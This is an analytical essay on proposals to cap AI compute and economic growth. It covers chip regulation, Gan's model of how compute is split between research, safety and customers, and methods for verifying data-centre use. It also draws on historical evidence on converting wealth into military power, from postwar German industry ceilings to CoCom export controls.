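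The same chip can train a dangerous model, recommend films or search for new drugs, so an inspector who wants to stop only the dangerous work has to look at what people are doing. These critics doubt that any technical method can identify that work while protecting everyone else's privacy. They also worry that a government that controlled the world's compute would have enormous power, and that an authoritarian one might use it to stay in office permanently. Some of them still accept export controls and identity checks on buyers but object to stricter regimes, whose drawbacks grow with their severity.

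In July 2026 Alexander replied to people who called the chip rules in Plan A a surveillance state. He compared the rules to US controls on medicines such as the sedative Xanax and the stimulant Adderall. Drug factories register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies do much the same. Plan A would require this of chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely. The medicine rules irritate doctors and patients and sometimes cause serious shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14.

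He expects the chip rules to add perhaps a few per cent to prices, and to move the chip industry from around the middle of American industries to around the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance. The percentile estimate is a compromise between his own guess of a move from the 40th to the 75th and a chip expert's guess of a move from the 20th to the 95th. He also points out that hardly anyone noticed when the Trump administration introduced several stricter-sounding requirements in January 2026 as conditions for selling certain chips to China, including laboratory tests of chips and checks on customers' customers.

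Alexander gives a good answer to the fear that governments would have to police ordinary people's devices. Phones and laptops are exempt from the rules. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world, which nobody could do in secret. The exemption might not last, though, if production of consumer devices roughly doubled. Plan A might then call for capping sales of the devices or redesigning their chips so that they could not train AI.

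The medicine comparison is weaker on general-purpose use. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can read, so those rules do reach the user. The equivalent for AI would be a record of what each customer did. Alexander doesn't want one, and Plan A would forbid companies from retaining consumers' data. Without that record, the comparison no longer explains how inspectors would tell permitted work from forbidden work. Controlled medicines also leak, but a patient who sells a few pills does limited harm, whereas a strict cap on AI might fail after one large leak. Control of AI chips would also give a government more and more power over the economy as AI took over more of the work, while control of Xanax gives it none because Xanax is not an input to other industries.

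On that last point, Alexander replies that Plan A would spread AI among 10 to 15 companies in several countries instead of leaving it with a few leaders. He is less confident than its authors that this would work, because a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power without those that disperse it.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if an outsider could confirm what kind of work a data centre was doing without reading the work itself. Inspectors could then monitor the data centre as they would a reactor, while its customers stayed anonymous. Giving one authority control over the supply would still be dangerous.

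### Dividing compute between customers and research

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sets out what such an outsider would have to measure. An AI company divides its compute among three uses, and the shares must satisfy:

**x + s + i = 1**

The shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and inference that serves customers (i) add up to 100%, so a minimum for one use sets a maximum for the other two combined. Kokotajlo's rule that at least 80% must serve customers leaves at most 20% for capability and safety research combined. AI Futures Project staff have also suggested minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

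Gan's model gives an idea of how much these rules would slow AI down. It starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Progress at any moment is proportional to the square root of the compute in capability research, so a quarter of the compute gives half the speed. A company's total compute doubles every six months. If capability research always gets half of it, the company reaches the end in 18 months. With any other constant share x, it takes t months, where:

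**2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83 ÷ √(x/0.5)**

| Rule | Share for capability research | Months to the end | Months until research has as much compute as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 | – |
| 80% for customers, the rest for capability research | 20% | 23.5 | 8 |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety | 5% | 33 | 20 |

Limiting research's share of compute slows capability growth but doesn't cap it. As the company buys more chips, even a 5% share eventually gives research more compute than it had at the start. To hold capability down permanently, the authority would have to keep lowering the share, limit total compute or, as Aguirre proposes, limit individual models. The six-month doubling is on the fast side. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute rose at that rate from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but Anthropic was among the fastest-growing AI companies.

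Gan mainly asks who should give up compute when a regulator wants more safety research. Taking it from customers delays no new capability, while taking it from capability research slows AI progress and makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when that research ends. In the baseline, taking compute only from customers is better if they would receive more than 63.5% of all compute once capability research ends. Below that share, capability research should give up some too. A regulator who took compute only from customers, mostly early on, could cut an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe to 51% without delaying any capability.

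The answer changes when a company devotes more than 64% of its compute to capability research. Above that share, slowing the research hurts customers less than rationing them would. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come out of capability research. This suggests limiting capability research at such a company needn't hurt ordinary users much. The other 73% includes serving free users, though, so the research share could be below 64%. The model also measures customers' services on an index, not in money, and takes its risk figures from an AI Futures Project example. Most importantly, it assumes the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the shares.

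### Telling the uses apart

Gan writes that enforcement requires "a meaningful distinction between inference, safety research, and capability research". Companies don't currently account for their compute this way. Anthropic describes its compute as a "single, fungible pool" and plans it as a whole. It estimates that safety work takes about 6% of its research compute, based on approximate labels for one week. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess the controls, but the agreement doesn't specify how they should divide their compute.

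Safety and capability research are particularly hard to separate. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of both, and companies know much more about their research than any regulator. The project would make companies publish the results, and nearly all the code, from their safety share. This removes much of the incentive to cheat, because a company that did capability research there would be paying for work that benefits its competitors. But any capability gains would spread to everyone. The project allows for this by assuming that the 25% safety share would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute in capability research. In the formula above, that brings the end forward from 33 months to about 28. The 80/20 rule avoids having to separate the two kinds of research, but a company could spend the whole 20% on capability.

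Hardware might separate training from inference. If the chips that serve customers could not train models, an authority could count training chips and leave the others alone. Data Center Frontier's *Jensen Huang Maps the AI Factory Era at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) describes new Nvidia systems that use technology from the chip company Groq for inference. But a chip that does inference well may still be able to train. Deloitte was also sceptical of forecasts that cheap inference-only chips would change the industry in 2026. Separate hardware would be less efficient too, because companies could no longer use the chips that serve customers for research when they are idle at night.

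Monitoring could do the same job with ordinary chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps record the traffic between machines. Before any inspection, the operator commits to a record of what the machines did. Inspectors then choose entries at random and repeat the work in an isolated facility to see whether the results match.

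Random checks keep the cost down. If 1% of the entries were false, 1,000 checks would miss all the false ones only about once in 23,000 attempts. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside would probably have to be introduced gradually. Rodriguez and Cox put verification as a whole at 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. If companies spend about $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, that is $1–10 billion a year. Cost is therefore a weak objection. A stronger one is that some of the hardware isn't ready, as the AI Futures Project still lists hardware that could withstand a hostile government as something that needs to be developed. For rules within one country, it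 thinks that auditors with the access of a senior employee would be enough.

### When models do the research

Even perfect monitoring of this kind would only separate training from inference, and research increasingly happens through inference. An AI agent writing code for a new training method uses chips in the same way as one writing code for a bank, though the purpose is different. Telling the two apart matters more as models improve. In Gan's model, the AI at the end does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start with the same compute, so even a small amount of inference used for AI research could have a large effect.

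The 80/20 rule sorts inference by user instead of purpose. Work for outside customers counts towards the 80%, and a company's own research agents count towards the 20%. Auditors can check much of this from contracts and internal records. But some customers do AI research themselves, and records of customers' requests can help train the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore stop companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside.

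It also suggests that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do. The Institute for Progress would instead have experts specify which kinds of automated research carried severe risks. If these passed a threshold, governments would encourage companies to move compute and staff into serving customers, new applications or safety. Both proposals require someone to examine the content of research inside AI companies. That is far less intrusive than reading everyone's conversations, but the need for it supports the critics' claim that counting chips is not enough.

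Aguirre's speed limit would apply to any system that performed more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the output of roughly 100,000 H100s, whether it was designing a new model or running a logistics company. The economic cost would depend on what counted as one system. If each customer's assistant counted separately, a company could serve any number of customers. But Aguirre defines a system as connected networks and software taken together, so in an automated economy the limit would restrict large teams of AI workers, which could be the main source of growth.

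## The case that wealth converts into power slowly and with losses

Premise 1 of the argument for capping wealth is that wealth converts readily into dangerous capability. Some people reject this premise because they think conversion is so slow and wasteful that the size of an economy is a poor guide to what its owners will soon be able to do. If they are right, an authority may not need to cap wealth or ration chips. Their idea comes from the study of international politics, where scholars have long tried to explain why rich, well-armed countries sometimes lose to poorer ones.

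### Resources that suit one purpose

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin called this puzzle "the paradox of unrealized power". He thought the stronger side's resources were often wrong for the job, like a strong bridge hand in a game of poker. The more common explanation is that the stronger side lacked the skill or the will to use what it had, as many said of the United States in Vietnam. Nuclear bombers help deter a nuclear attack, but they were no help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Some resources even do harm in the wrong setting. For example, a candidate for mayor would lose the election by threatening voters with nuclear attack.

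Baldwin therefore wanted analysts to specify who is trying to get whom to do what before they count anyone's resources. An architect can't tell whether he has enough materials until he knows whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral. By this standard, "dangerous capability" is too vague for premise 1, because a country might convert its wealth easily into warships, slowly into nuclear weapons and hardly at all into the loyalty of its neighbours.

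Ross (2018), in *On the fungibility of economic power*, examined the last of these by studying small states in maritime East Asia that had come to depend heavily on trade with China while the American navy still dominated the surrounding seas. Economic dependence alone did not make them side with China. Ross also notes that the same economic leverage can be enough for one task but not another. Taiwan's reliance on the mainland economy may let China deter a declaration of independence without letting it compel unification.

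In *Power analysis*, Guzzini (2010) agrees with Baldwin that "conversion failure" is a bad explanation, because it can excuse any defeat by claiming that the loser had the power and merely failed to use it. But Guzzini also explains that an analyst who redefines power for every situation, as Baldwin does, can no longer predict much. Whoever enforces a cap has to predict, because they need to notice a threatening factory or budget before anyone has used it.

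In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, Art (1996) replied to the sceptics that military force is fungible to a degree, and wealth more so. Force affects matters other than war because governments link issues when they bargain. In 1967, for example, as American politicians talked of bringing troops home, West Germany's central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for American gold. Art also argued that leaders can often roughly judge each other's strength. Guzzini answers that these estimates rest on a shared convention, which any leader can challenge.

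The dispute matters less for premise 1 than it might seem. Baldwin himself ranked money among the most adaptable resources. He contrasted the owner of an oilfield, who can easily turn it into a factory, with the owner of a nuclear deterrent, who can't easily turn it into leadership of the Third World. Paying for a stronger AI model is much more like the oilfield, because chips, electricity and skilled work are for sale unless a government forbids the sale. Baldwin's doubts apply more strongly once the model's owner tries to use it to make other people do something.

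### Latent power and military power

Mearsheimer (2001), in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, calls a state's wealth and population its latent power. Its military power is the strength of the forces it has actually built. States differ in how much of their wealth they spend on their forces, how efficiently they spend it and what kinds of force they buy. Leaving aside the kind of force, the relationship is:

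**military output = wealth × share spent × efficiency**

Between 1840 and 1860, Britain held close to 70% of the industrial wealth of Europe's great powers, while France never held more than 16%. Yet nineteenth-century Britain spent a smaller share of its wealth on defence than any of its rivals, and much of that went on a navy, which couldn't conquer the Continent. The other powers never formed a coalition against Britain. The United States was rich enough to be a great power by 1850 but didn't start building the forces of one until 1898. The political scientist Joseph Nye writes in RealClearWorld's *Economic Power Trumps Military Might* (2011) that the United States had the world's largest economy for 70 years before it became a military superpower.

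These long delays are weak evidence that conversion is slow, because neither country was trying to convert. British leaders saw little use for a large army that would have to cross the Channel to fight, and the Americans could dominate their own hemisphere with a tiny one. Between 1941 and 1945 the United States did try, and spent roughly $306 billion on the war, about three times its output in 1940. Germany rearmed quickly too. By most of the estimates Ross cites, its military spending rose more than eightfold between 1933 and 1935. Its factories, which had been making no military aircraft, built 840 in 1934 and 1,823 in 1935. A foreign government that counted on slow conversion would have had about two years to correct that assumption.

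The evidence on efficiency is better for the sceptics. By 1942 Germany had conquered so much of Europe that its economy was more than three times as strong as the Soviet Union's, and the two countries spent almost the same share of national income on the war, 63% and 61%. Yet the Soviet Union built 24,446 tanks that year to Germany's 9,200, and about ten times as many artillery pieces. Taken at face value, these figures mean the Soviet Union built about eight times as many tanks relative to its war spending. The true gap was probably smaller, since Germany was also building submarines and could not fully exploit the economies it had seized. Mearsheimer attributes the difference mainly to Soviet industry being much better organised for mass production.

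Losses of this size make wealth a crude target for a cap. An authority that watched only national income in 1942 would have focused on the wrong country's tank production. But Mearsheimer still wrote that China, if it became especially wealthy, "could readily become a military superpower".

China has since become much richer, but its record of turning wealth into military power is mixed. Saxena's *Lost in Conversion* describes shipbuilding as the clearest success. One state company, with about a fifth of the world's shipbuilding capacity, builds container ships alongside destroyers and aircraft carriers, so it can move workers, steel and dry docks between them. American analysts expect China's navy to have 435 ships by 2030, compared with 294 for the United States. The Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, has done worse. Officials bought substandard equipment through personal connections,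 and the government removed the force's commander in 2023. Saxena notes that outsiders can read such purges as proof of deep corruption or as a sign that the leadership is correcting it. Commercial shipbuilding helps the navy because cargo ships and warships need many of the same resources, just as serving AI models to customers and training new ones use many of the same chips.

### Beckley's measure

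Michael Beckley, another political scientist, tried to estimate how much of a country's wealth is free for conversion. In *The Power of Nations* (2018) he argued that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, overrates countries that are poor and populous. Such countries use up most of what they produce in feeding, policing and protecting their own people. Mearsheimer had met the same problem. Britain and Russia had similar total output in the nineteenth century, but Russian peasants ate much of what they grew, so he measured wealth before 1960 by iron, steel and energy instead. Beckley's solution was to multiply GDP by GDP per head:

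**score = GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population**

Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, one with 50 million people and the other with 500 million. They rank equally on GDP alone, but the less populous country's Beckley score is ten times higher.

Beckley compared the score with the outcomes of wars and lesser military disputes involving great powers over about two hundred years. He also examined several long rivalries, including Britain's with China, which had the larger economy when it lost the First Opium War in 1842. The score predicted winners more accurately than GDP did, and more accurately than a widely used index that combines population, urban population, iron and steel, energy, troops and military spending. When he substituted his score for the usual measures in recently published statistical studies, the fit improved in most of them.

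Disputes are an unrepresentative sample of how power is used, however, because a government that expects to lose will often give way before any dispute begins, and its concession never enters the data. Counting wins and losses also misses some influence. Baldwin, in *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), imagined a country that raises its chance of getting its way from 10% to 90% and is then unlucky. A test like Beckley's would record a failure. And predicting the winner of a war doesn't show how long the winner took to turn its wealth into an army, which is what someone enforcing a cap would most want to know.

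Beckley's result also supports the sceptics less than it may seem to. It shows that total output is a misleading measure of power, but the better measure still uses only output and population. If the population stays the same, the score rises with the square of output, so an economy that became 22 times larger would score 484 times higher. Because the score ranks countries against each other, the increase would matter only if rivals grew more slowly. Even so, an economy that grows by automating work raises output per person, and in Beckley's account that kind of growth leaves the most resources to spare.

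### Nuclear weapons

The gap between wealth and capability is widest for nuclear weapons. Japan has one of the world's largest economies but no nuclear weapons. North Korea, which first tested one in 2006, has an economy less than 1% the size of Japan's. It made up for this by concentrating its effort. Outside estimates put its military spending at around a quarter of output, and it kept its weapons programme going after a famine in the 1990s. Olson observed that rich countries can give up luxuries in wartime, whereas North Korea's government gave up things its people needed.

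A nuclear bomb is also cheap compared with a large war. The Manhattan Project built the first ones in about three years and cost the United States about $2 billion, less than 1% of the $306 billion it spent on the war. Scientists in later programmes already knew that a bomb would work, but many programmes took longer because they had fewer specialists or had to hide their work.

Statistical studies find that a country's economic strength affects how likely it is to seek nuclear weapons, but not linearly. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way followed about 150 countries from 1945 to 2000 and separated those that explored nuclear weapons from those that pursued or acquired them. Among poor countries, rising income per head made proliferation more likely. Among rich ones, the effect levelled off and then reversed. A country was also more likely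 to seek a bomb if it had a basic industrial capacity and a long-standing rival, and less likely if a great power had promised to defend it.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke analysed separately which countries started nuclear weapons programmes and which possessed weapons. Fear of other countries helped explain both. Technical capacity, measured by factors such as uranium deposits, engineers and electricity supply, helped explain which countries started a programme, while economic capacity helped explain which ended up with weapons. Countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start. Only about ten countries have built a bomb, so all these estimates depend on a small number of decisions.

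The nuclear record weakens the case for capping wealth. Japan grew rich without building a bomb, so a cap on its economy was unnecessary. North Korea built one despite its poverty, so a cap could have stopped it only by making the country even poorer. A country's enemies, allies and uranium were better predictors of whether it would build a bomb than its GDP.

Japan is a poor example of slow conversion, though. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France and all of it under inspection. It has not built a bomb because of public opinion, its treaty commitments and American protection, and any of these could change faster than an economy could. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that converting plutonium metal into weapon components would take seven to ten days, compared with one to three months for spent reactor fuel and three to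 twelve months for low-enriched uranium. "Wealth" covers everything from a bank balance, which is years away from a bomb, to a store of plutonium, which is days away. A finished AI data centre is near the plutonium end of that range, because its owner can quickly switch it to training.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case for slow conversion in AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for almost forty years, because the main benefit came from rearranging the whole factory around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over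 decades too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system has little power if people give it no access to bank accounts, factories or weapons. So they would focus on making society resilient, for instance through better defences against cyberattacks and limits on what AI systems may do without approval. They oppose trying to stop the technology from spreading, partly because governments would struggle to enforce such a policy and partly because it would leave a few companies in control.

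This is a strong argument about how soon AI will change hospitals and law firms. It is weaker as an answer to premise 1, because most of the delay it describes comes after a company has turned its money into a capable model. A cap on AI capability would fail on the day the company finished training the model, even if hospitals took years to adopt it. The developer's own researchers can start using the model at once, because they need no regulator's approval and work for the organisation that understands it best. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need approval either, although Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first.

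Slow adoption would still help a cap meant to prevent harm rather than limit capability itself. If a dangerous use required new factories or a reorganised army, an enforcer would have years to detect it. Slow adoption wouldn't help much against a use that required only software.

Slow adoption also weakens the growth argument against caps. If AI takes decades to raise living standards, people lose less from a pause of a few years than opponents of caps suppose. Someone can't consistently argue that AI will be adopted too slowly to be dangerous this decade and that a pause this decade would deprive people of enormous prosperity.

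Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the scope of their claim. In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Later that year they wrote an article with Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such an AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon it might come.

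### If machines do the converting

Most of the losses and delays in this history came from people. German managers organised their factories badly, Chinese officials took bribes, and factory owners needed decades to work out how to use electric motors. The main reply to the sceptics is that automated labour might remove many of these obstacles. For example, a company with one capable AI engineer can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, while a country needs years to train more human engineers.

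Automation could also raise the share of output that a government can divert. Even in 1943, when Germany and the Soviet Union were fighting for survival, Germany spent no more than 70% of its national income on the war and the Soviet Union 61%, because workers and soldiers have to eat. Suppose people consume 80% of output before automation, and the economy then grows 22-fold. Their old standard of living would take up less than 4% of the new output, so a ruthless government could hold them to it and spend the other 96% on whatever it liked. Even a government that gave everybody five times as much as before would have more than 80% left.

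If the share of spending lost to waste stays constant as the economy grows, waste protects a cap only for a while. An actor who loses seven-eighths of what he spends can make up the loss by becoming eight times richer. That takes about 105 years at 2% annual growth, which is long enough for most purposes, but less than three and a half years at Plan A's 85%. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest in an ordinary economy, where growth is slow and people do the work.

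Some frictions would remain even then. Power stations and chip factories take time to build, and drug trials take time to show how patients respond. Laws can deliberately preserve other delays, for example by requiring a person to approve certain decisions, although a government that feared a rival would be tempted to drop the requirement. Baldwin's problem would also remain, since a state with millions of automated engineers might build almost any weapon it wanted and still fail to win over a foreign population, but this would do little to reassure people who wanted the cap because they feared the weapon.

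Automation's effect on a country's motive to arm is harder to predict than its effect on the other things that slow the conversion of wealth into power. Rapid growth could make countries such as Japan feel safer without nuclear weapons, or it could frighten their neighbours into arming first.

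## What happened when governments limited an economy to limit its military strength

The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War began with a short list of war goods and ended up covering nearly everything. After the Second World War the Allies set ceilings on German industry, and a few years later the West restricted its trade with the Soviet bloc. Both sets of limits ended up much narrower than at their widest, partly because the governments enforcing them didn't want to bear the cost. If narrow limits usually fail, these should have widened as the blockade did.

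### The ceilings on German industry

In 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed destroying the German industries most useful for war and turning Germany into a mainly agricultural country. The Allies never adopted his proposal, though it influenced the first American orders for the occupation. At Potsdam in August 1945 the American, British and Soviet governments agreed on a milder plan to remove Germany's "war potential" but leave its people enough industry to live without foreign aid, at a standard no higher than the average for continental Europe outside the Soviet Union.

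In March 1946 these three powers and France, the fourth occupier, turned the agreement into numbers. The American military government, OMGUS, explained the method in *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender* (1946). Economists started from an expected population of 66.5 million in 1949 and estimated what it would consume, including 1.7 pairs of shoes per person. They added the exports needed to pay for imported food and raw materials, then worked out how much steel, machinery and chemicals all this would take. The Allies could remove any factories not needed to produce those amounts as reparations.

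The planners sorted industries by their importance to war and to peaceful life. They banned arms, aircraft and seagoing ships outright, along with products they thought a peacetime economy didn't need, such as magnesium and radio transmitters. They also meant to end the production of ball bearings, synthetic petrol and synthetic rubber, but only once Germany could import these goods and pay for them. Steel, machinery and chemicals served both war and peace, so the planners set a ceiling for each. Makers of furniture, glass, pottery and bicycles could produce as much as their materials and money allowed. The planners even divided motorcycles by engine size, setting no limit on those below 60 cubic centimetres, allowing 10,000 a year with engines up to 250, and banning anything larger.

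| Industry | Before the war | March 1946 ceiling, all Germany | August 1947 ceiling, American and British zones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, per year | 19.2 million tons (1936) | 5.8 million tons | 10.7 million tons |
| Machine tools, per year | 645 million marks (1938) | 74 million marks | 170 million marks |
| Private cars, per year | 245,000 (1936) | 40,000 | 160,000 |

The planners expected the 1946 ceilings to hold German industry, apart from building, to 50–55% of its 1938 level. Their biggest difficulty was food, because Germany had lost about a quarter of its agricultural resources along with its eastern territories and had to export manufactured goods to pay for imported food. But the planners had cut metals, machinery and chemicals most severely, and these had made up two-thirds of prewar exports from what became the American and British zones.

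An American team under the economist Calvin Hoover had already concluded in September 1945 that the Allies could not disarm German industry while also maintaining the promised standard of living and making Germany pay for the occupation. In a cable to the Secretary of State (1945), Robert Murphy, the American political adviser in Germany, reported the team's verdict that the problem was "insoluble" and added that extreme cuts might spread chaos to the rest of Europe.

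### What the ceilings did

The ceilings had little direct effect on output, because German industry was producing far less than they allowed. At the start of 1946, output was barely a fifth of its prewar level, according to *The Audit of Defeat*, a history of the postwar German economy. Most of the machinery had survived. Broken transport links, barriers between the occupation zones and economic controls held back recovery more than any shortage of factories did.

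The plan did cause some indirect damage. Its first version marked about 1,800 West German plants for dismantling, and their owners had no reason to repair or improve machines that the Allies might soon take away. By one estimate, this fear reduced West Germany's industrial capital by almost 3% between 1945 and 1948, nearly as much as the removals themselves, which took only about 4%.

By early 1947, the United States and Britain were limiting industry in their zones of Germany while their taxpayers spent nearly $600 million a year to prevent starvation there. The ceilings on production can't have caused most of this expense, since production was still far below them. But they ruled out the exports with which Germans might eventually have paid for their own food.

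Former president Herbert Hoover made this objection after President Truman sent him to Germany. In his report, which OMGUS printed in its *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947), he argued that Europe could recover only by producing more, and that the rest of Europe couldn't do so without German industry. He still wanted Germany completely disarmed, with no army, navy or air force for a generation or two. The Allies would destroy its arms factories, and other countries would strictly enforce these limits, which were much narrower than those in the 1946 plan.

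In August 1947 the American and British governments raised the ceilings on industry in their zones to roughly the 1936 level of production. Because so many refugees had arrived, the *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images) put the new capacity per person at about 75% of the 1936 figure. It also concluded that the first plan had set the steel ceiling too low to supply even the depressed economy it envisaged. The new list of plants to dismantle in the two zones had only 859 entries, and the French listed another 176 in their zone.

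The first plan had lasted 17 months on paper and less in practice. General Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, stopped reparations deliveries to the Soviet and French zones in May 1946, barely a month after the first shipment to the Soviet Union. Money was one reason, but the American government also came to want a strong West Germany on its side as relations with the Soviet Union got worse. Enforcers without a second enemy to worry about might have kept the cap longer.

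### What replaced them

Over the next few years the Western allies replaced the industrial ceilings with limits on particular weapons. In 1952 West Germany and five other European countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and it joined NATO the following year. Inspectors from the Western European Union, a smaller alliance, checked its arms production. By 1960 West Germany was making about 34 million tons of steel a year, more than three times the 1947 ceiling for the American and British zones, and its people were far richer than before the war.

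Narrow limits had failed in Germany before. The Treaty of Versailles banned military aircraft after the First World War, but Germany built them when it rearmed in the 1930s. That ban was as specific as those of 1954. The difference in 1954 was that West Germany had allies who stationed troops on its soil, promised to defend it and could see what its factories were making.

Like Japan, West Germany grew rich without building nuclear weapons. But by the 1950s its allies no longer wanted it to be militarily weak. They wanted it to provide soldiers, and it eventually had nearly half a million, so its record isn't evidence that narrow limits kept it weak.

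The occupation of Germany is a poor model for a treaty between rivals. Germany had surrendered unconditionally, so the Allies could send an officer into any factory. The United States and China would have to negotiate for that access, and each would have to limit its own economy as well as the other's. The cost of a broad cap would then fall on their own citizens, who would probably tolerate it even less than Americans tolerated paying for German food.

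### What counts as a strategic good

Western governments didn't control the Soviet economy, so they could restrict only what they sold to it. In 1950 the United States and six European allies set up the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) to keep common lists of goods that members would not freely export to communist countries. Members could identify arms and nuclear materials easily enough, but they found it much harder to decide which goods with both military and civilian uses were "strategic".

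*An Analytical Framework for a Study of Economic Warfare* (1951), by analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency, argued that it was a mistake to choose which goods to withhold by how close they were to weapons. In its example, the West stops selling rifles to the Soviet bloc but keeps selling it cotton, which frees workers to make rifles, just as Lend-Lease supplies had freed Soviet resources for other uses. In the long run, the paper argued, the West could cut Soviet aircraft production by withholding any of several goods: aircraft, the machine tools that shape their parts, the steel in those tools, the cobalt in the steel or the food that the cobalt workers eat. Closeness to a weapon matters more in a short war, because a country with a year's stock of cobalt can keep making alloy steel for a year after its supplies stop.

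Like Olson, the CIA's analysts doubted that any single import was indispensable. They preferred to ask what it would cost the bloc to replace each one. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, builds a definition on the same idea. A good is strategic if the importing country is relatively inefficient at producing it and needs it, directly or indirectly, for its military strategy. The benefit of importing it is:

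**resources freed = cost of making the good at home − cost of the exports that pay for it**

Suppose Soviet industry needs 100 workers for a year to build a machine, but could import one in exchange for timber that 20 workers can cut in the same time. Importing the machine frees 80 workers. If cloth that also takes 100 workers a year to make can be imported in exchange for timber that takes 95 workers to cut, importing the cloth frees only five. An embargo on the machine would therefore do 16 times as much damage as an embargo on the cloth, even if the cloth was for military uniforms and the machine made tractors.

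On this definition, bread can be more strategic than rifles for a country that is good at making rifles and bad at farming, as the Soviet Union roughly was by the 1970s. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States restricted grain sales in 1980, but Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community helped the Soviet Union get around the embargo. *Economic Leverage on the Soviet Union in the 1980s* (Becker, 1984) describes the American disagreement over selling the grain. Supporters said the sales used up foreign currency that the Soviet Union would otherwise spend on Western technology. Opponents replied that growing the grain at home would have cost the Soviet Union far more.

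A government can use the definition to rank goods, but not to decide where the list should end, because almost any import frees some resources. The CIA's analysts thought that face powder and rubber balloons could never be strategic, but even importing balloons would have freed resources if Soviet planners would otherwise have made their own rather than gone without. Førland points out that this is why contraband lists grew to cover almost everything in both world wars.

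During the Korean War, the US Commerce Department effectively treated all goods as strategic and called for a complete embargo, whatever the cost to Western economies. The US government adopted only part of this policy, ending all trade with China and North Korea but allowing a little to continue with the Soviet Union.

The Commerce Department was right that almost everything helps an enemy a little. But an embargo also hurts the countries that impose it, and the CIA's figures suggest that even a complete one would have done the bloc little direct harm. In 1950 the West sold the bloc about $1.5 billion of goods, while the bloc's output was about $125 billion. If making those goods at home had taken three times as many resources as making the exports that paid for them, losing them all would have cost the bloc $3 billion, or 2.4% of its output. An economy growing by 5% a year makes that up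 in about six months. But the analysts thought losing Western technology could hurt far more in the long run, because some of those imports contained the results of more than a century of development.

### The allies' shorter lists

Western Europe had much more to lose from an embargo than the United States did. American officials estimated that Western Europe would need $5–6 billion of imports from Eastern Europe during the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery. Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which Germany had overrun a few years earlier, were also afraid of provoking the Soviet Union. Førland notes that if Western governments really believed Soviet leaders were bent on expansion, the logical policy was to stop all trade with them. West European governments refused to go that far, probably because they feared the consequences.

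*Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) describes how the allies reached a settlement. In early 1950 the main American control list had 167 items that were directly useful to armed forces or contained advanced technology, and a second list had about 300 items of general industrial importance. The Korean War made the European allies more willing to accept controls this broad, and CoCom's lists grew to 474 items. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end American aid to countries that exported embargoed goods but let the president make exceptions. The State Department opposed coercing allies, and the threat lost its force when Marshall Plan aid ended.

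After the fighting in Korea stopped, Britain pressed for shorter lists, and in August 1954 CoCom's members agreed to cut them to 252 items. The embargo list fell from 270 items to 167. In return, the allies improved their enforcement. American officials then brought their list broadly into line with CoCom's.

The lists did widen, as people who expect narrow limits to fail would predict, but only while the allies feared a larger war. Once that fear faded, they dropped the controls that cost them most and checked the rest more carefully. CoCom lasted until 1994, while the first German plan lasted less than two years. A short list that every supplier accepts may therefore last longer than a long one that its enforcers resent.

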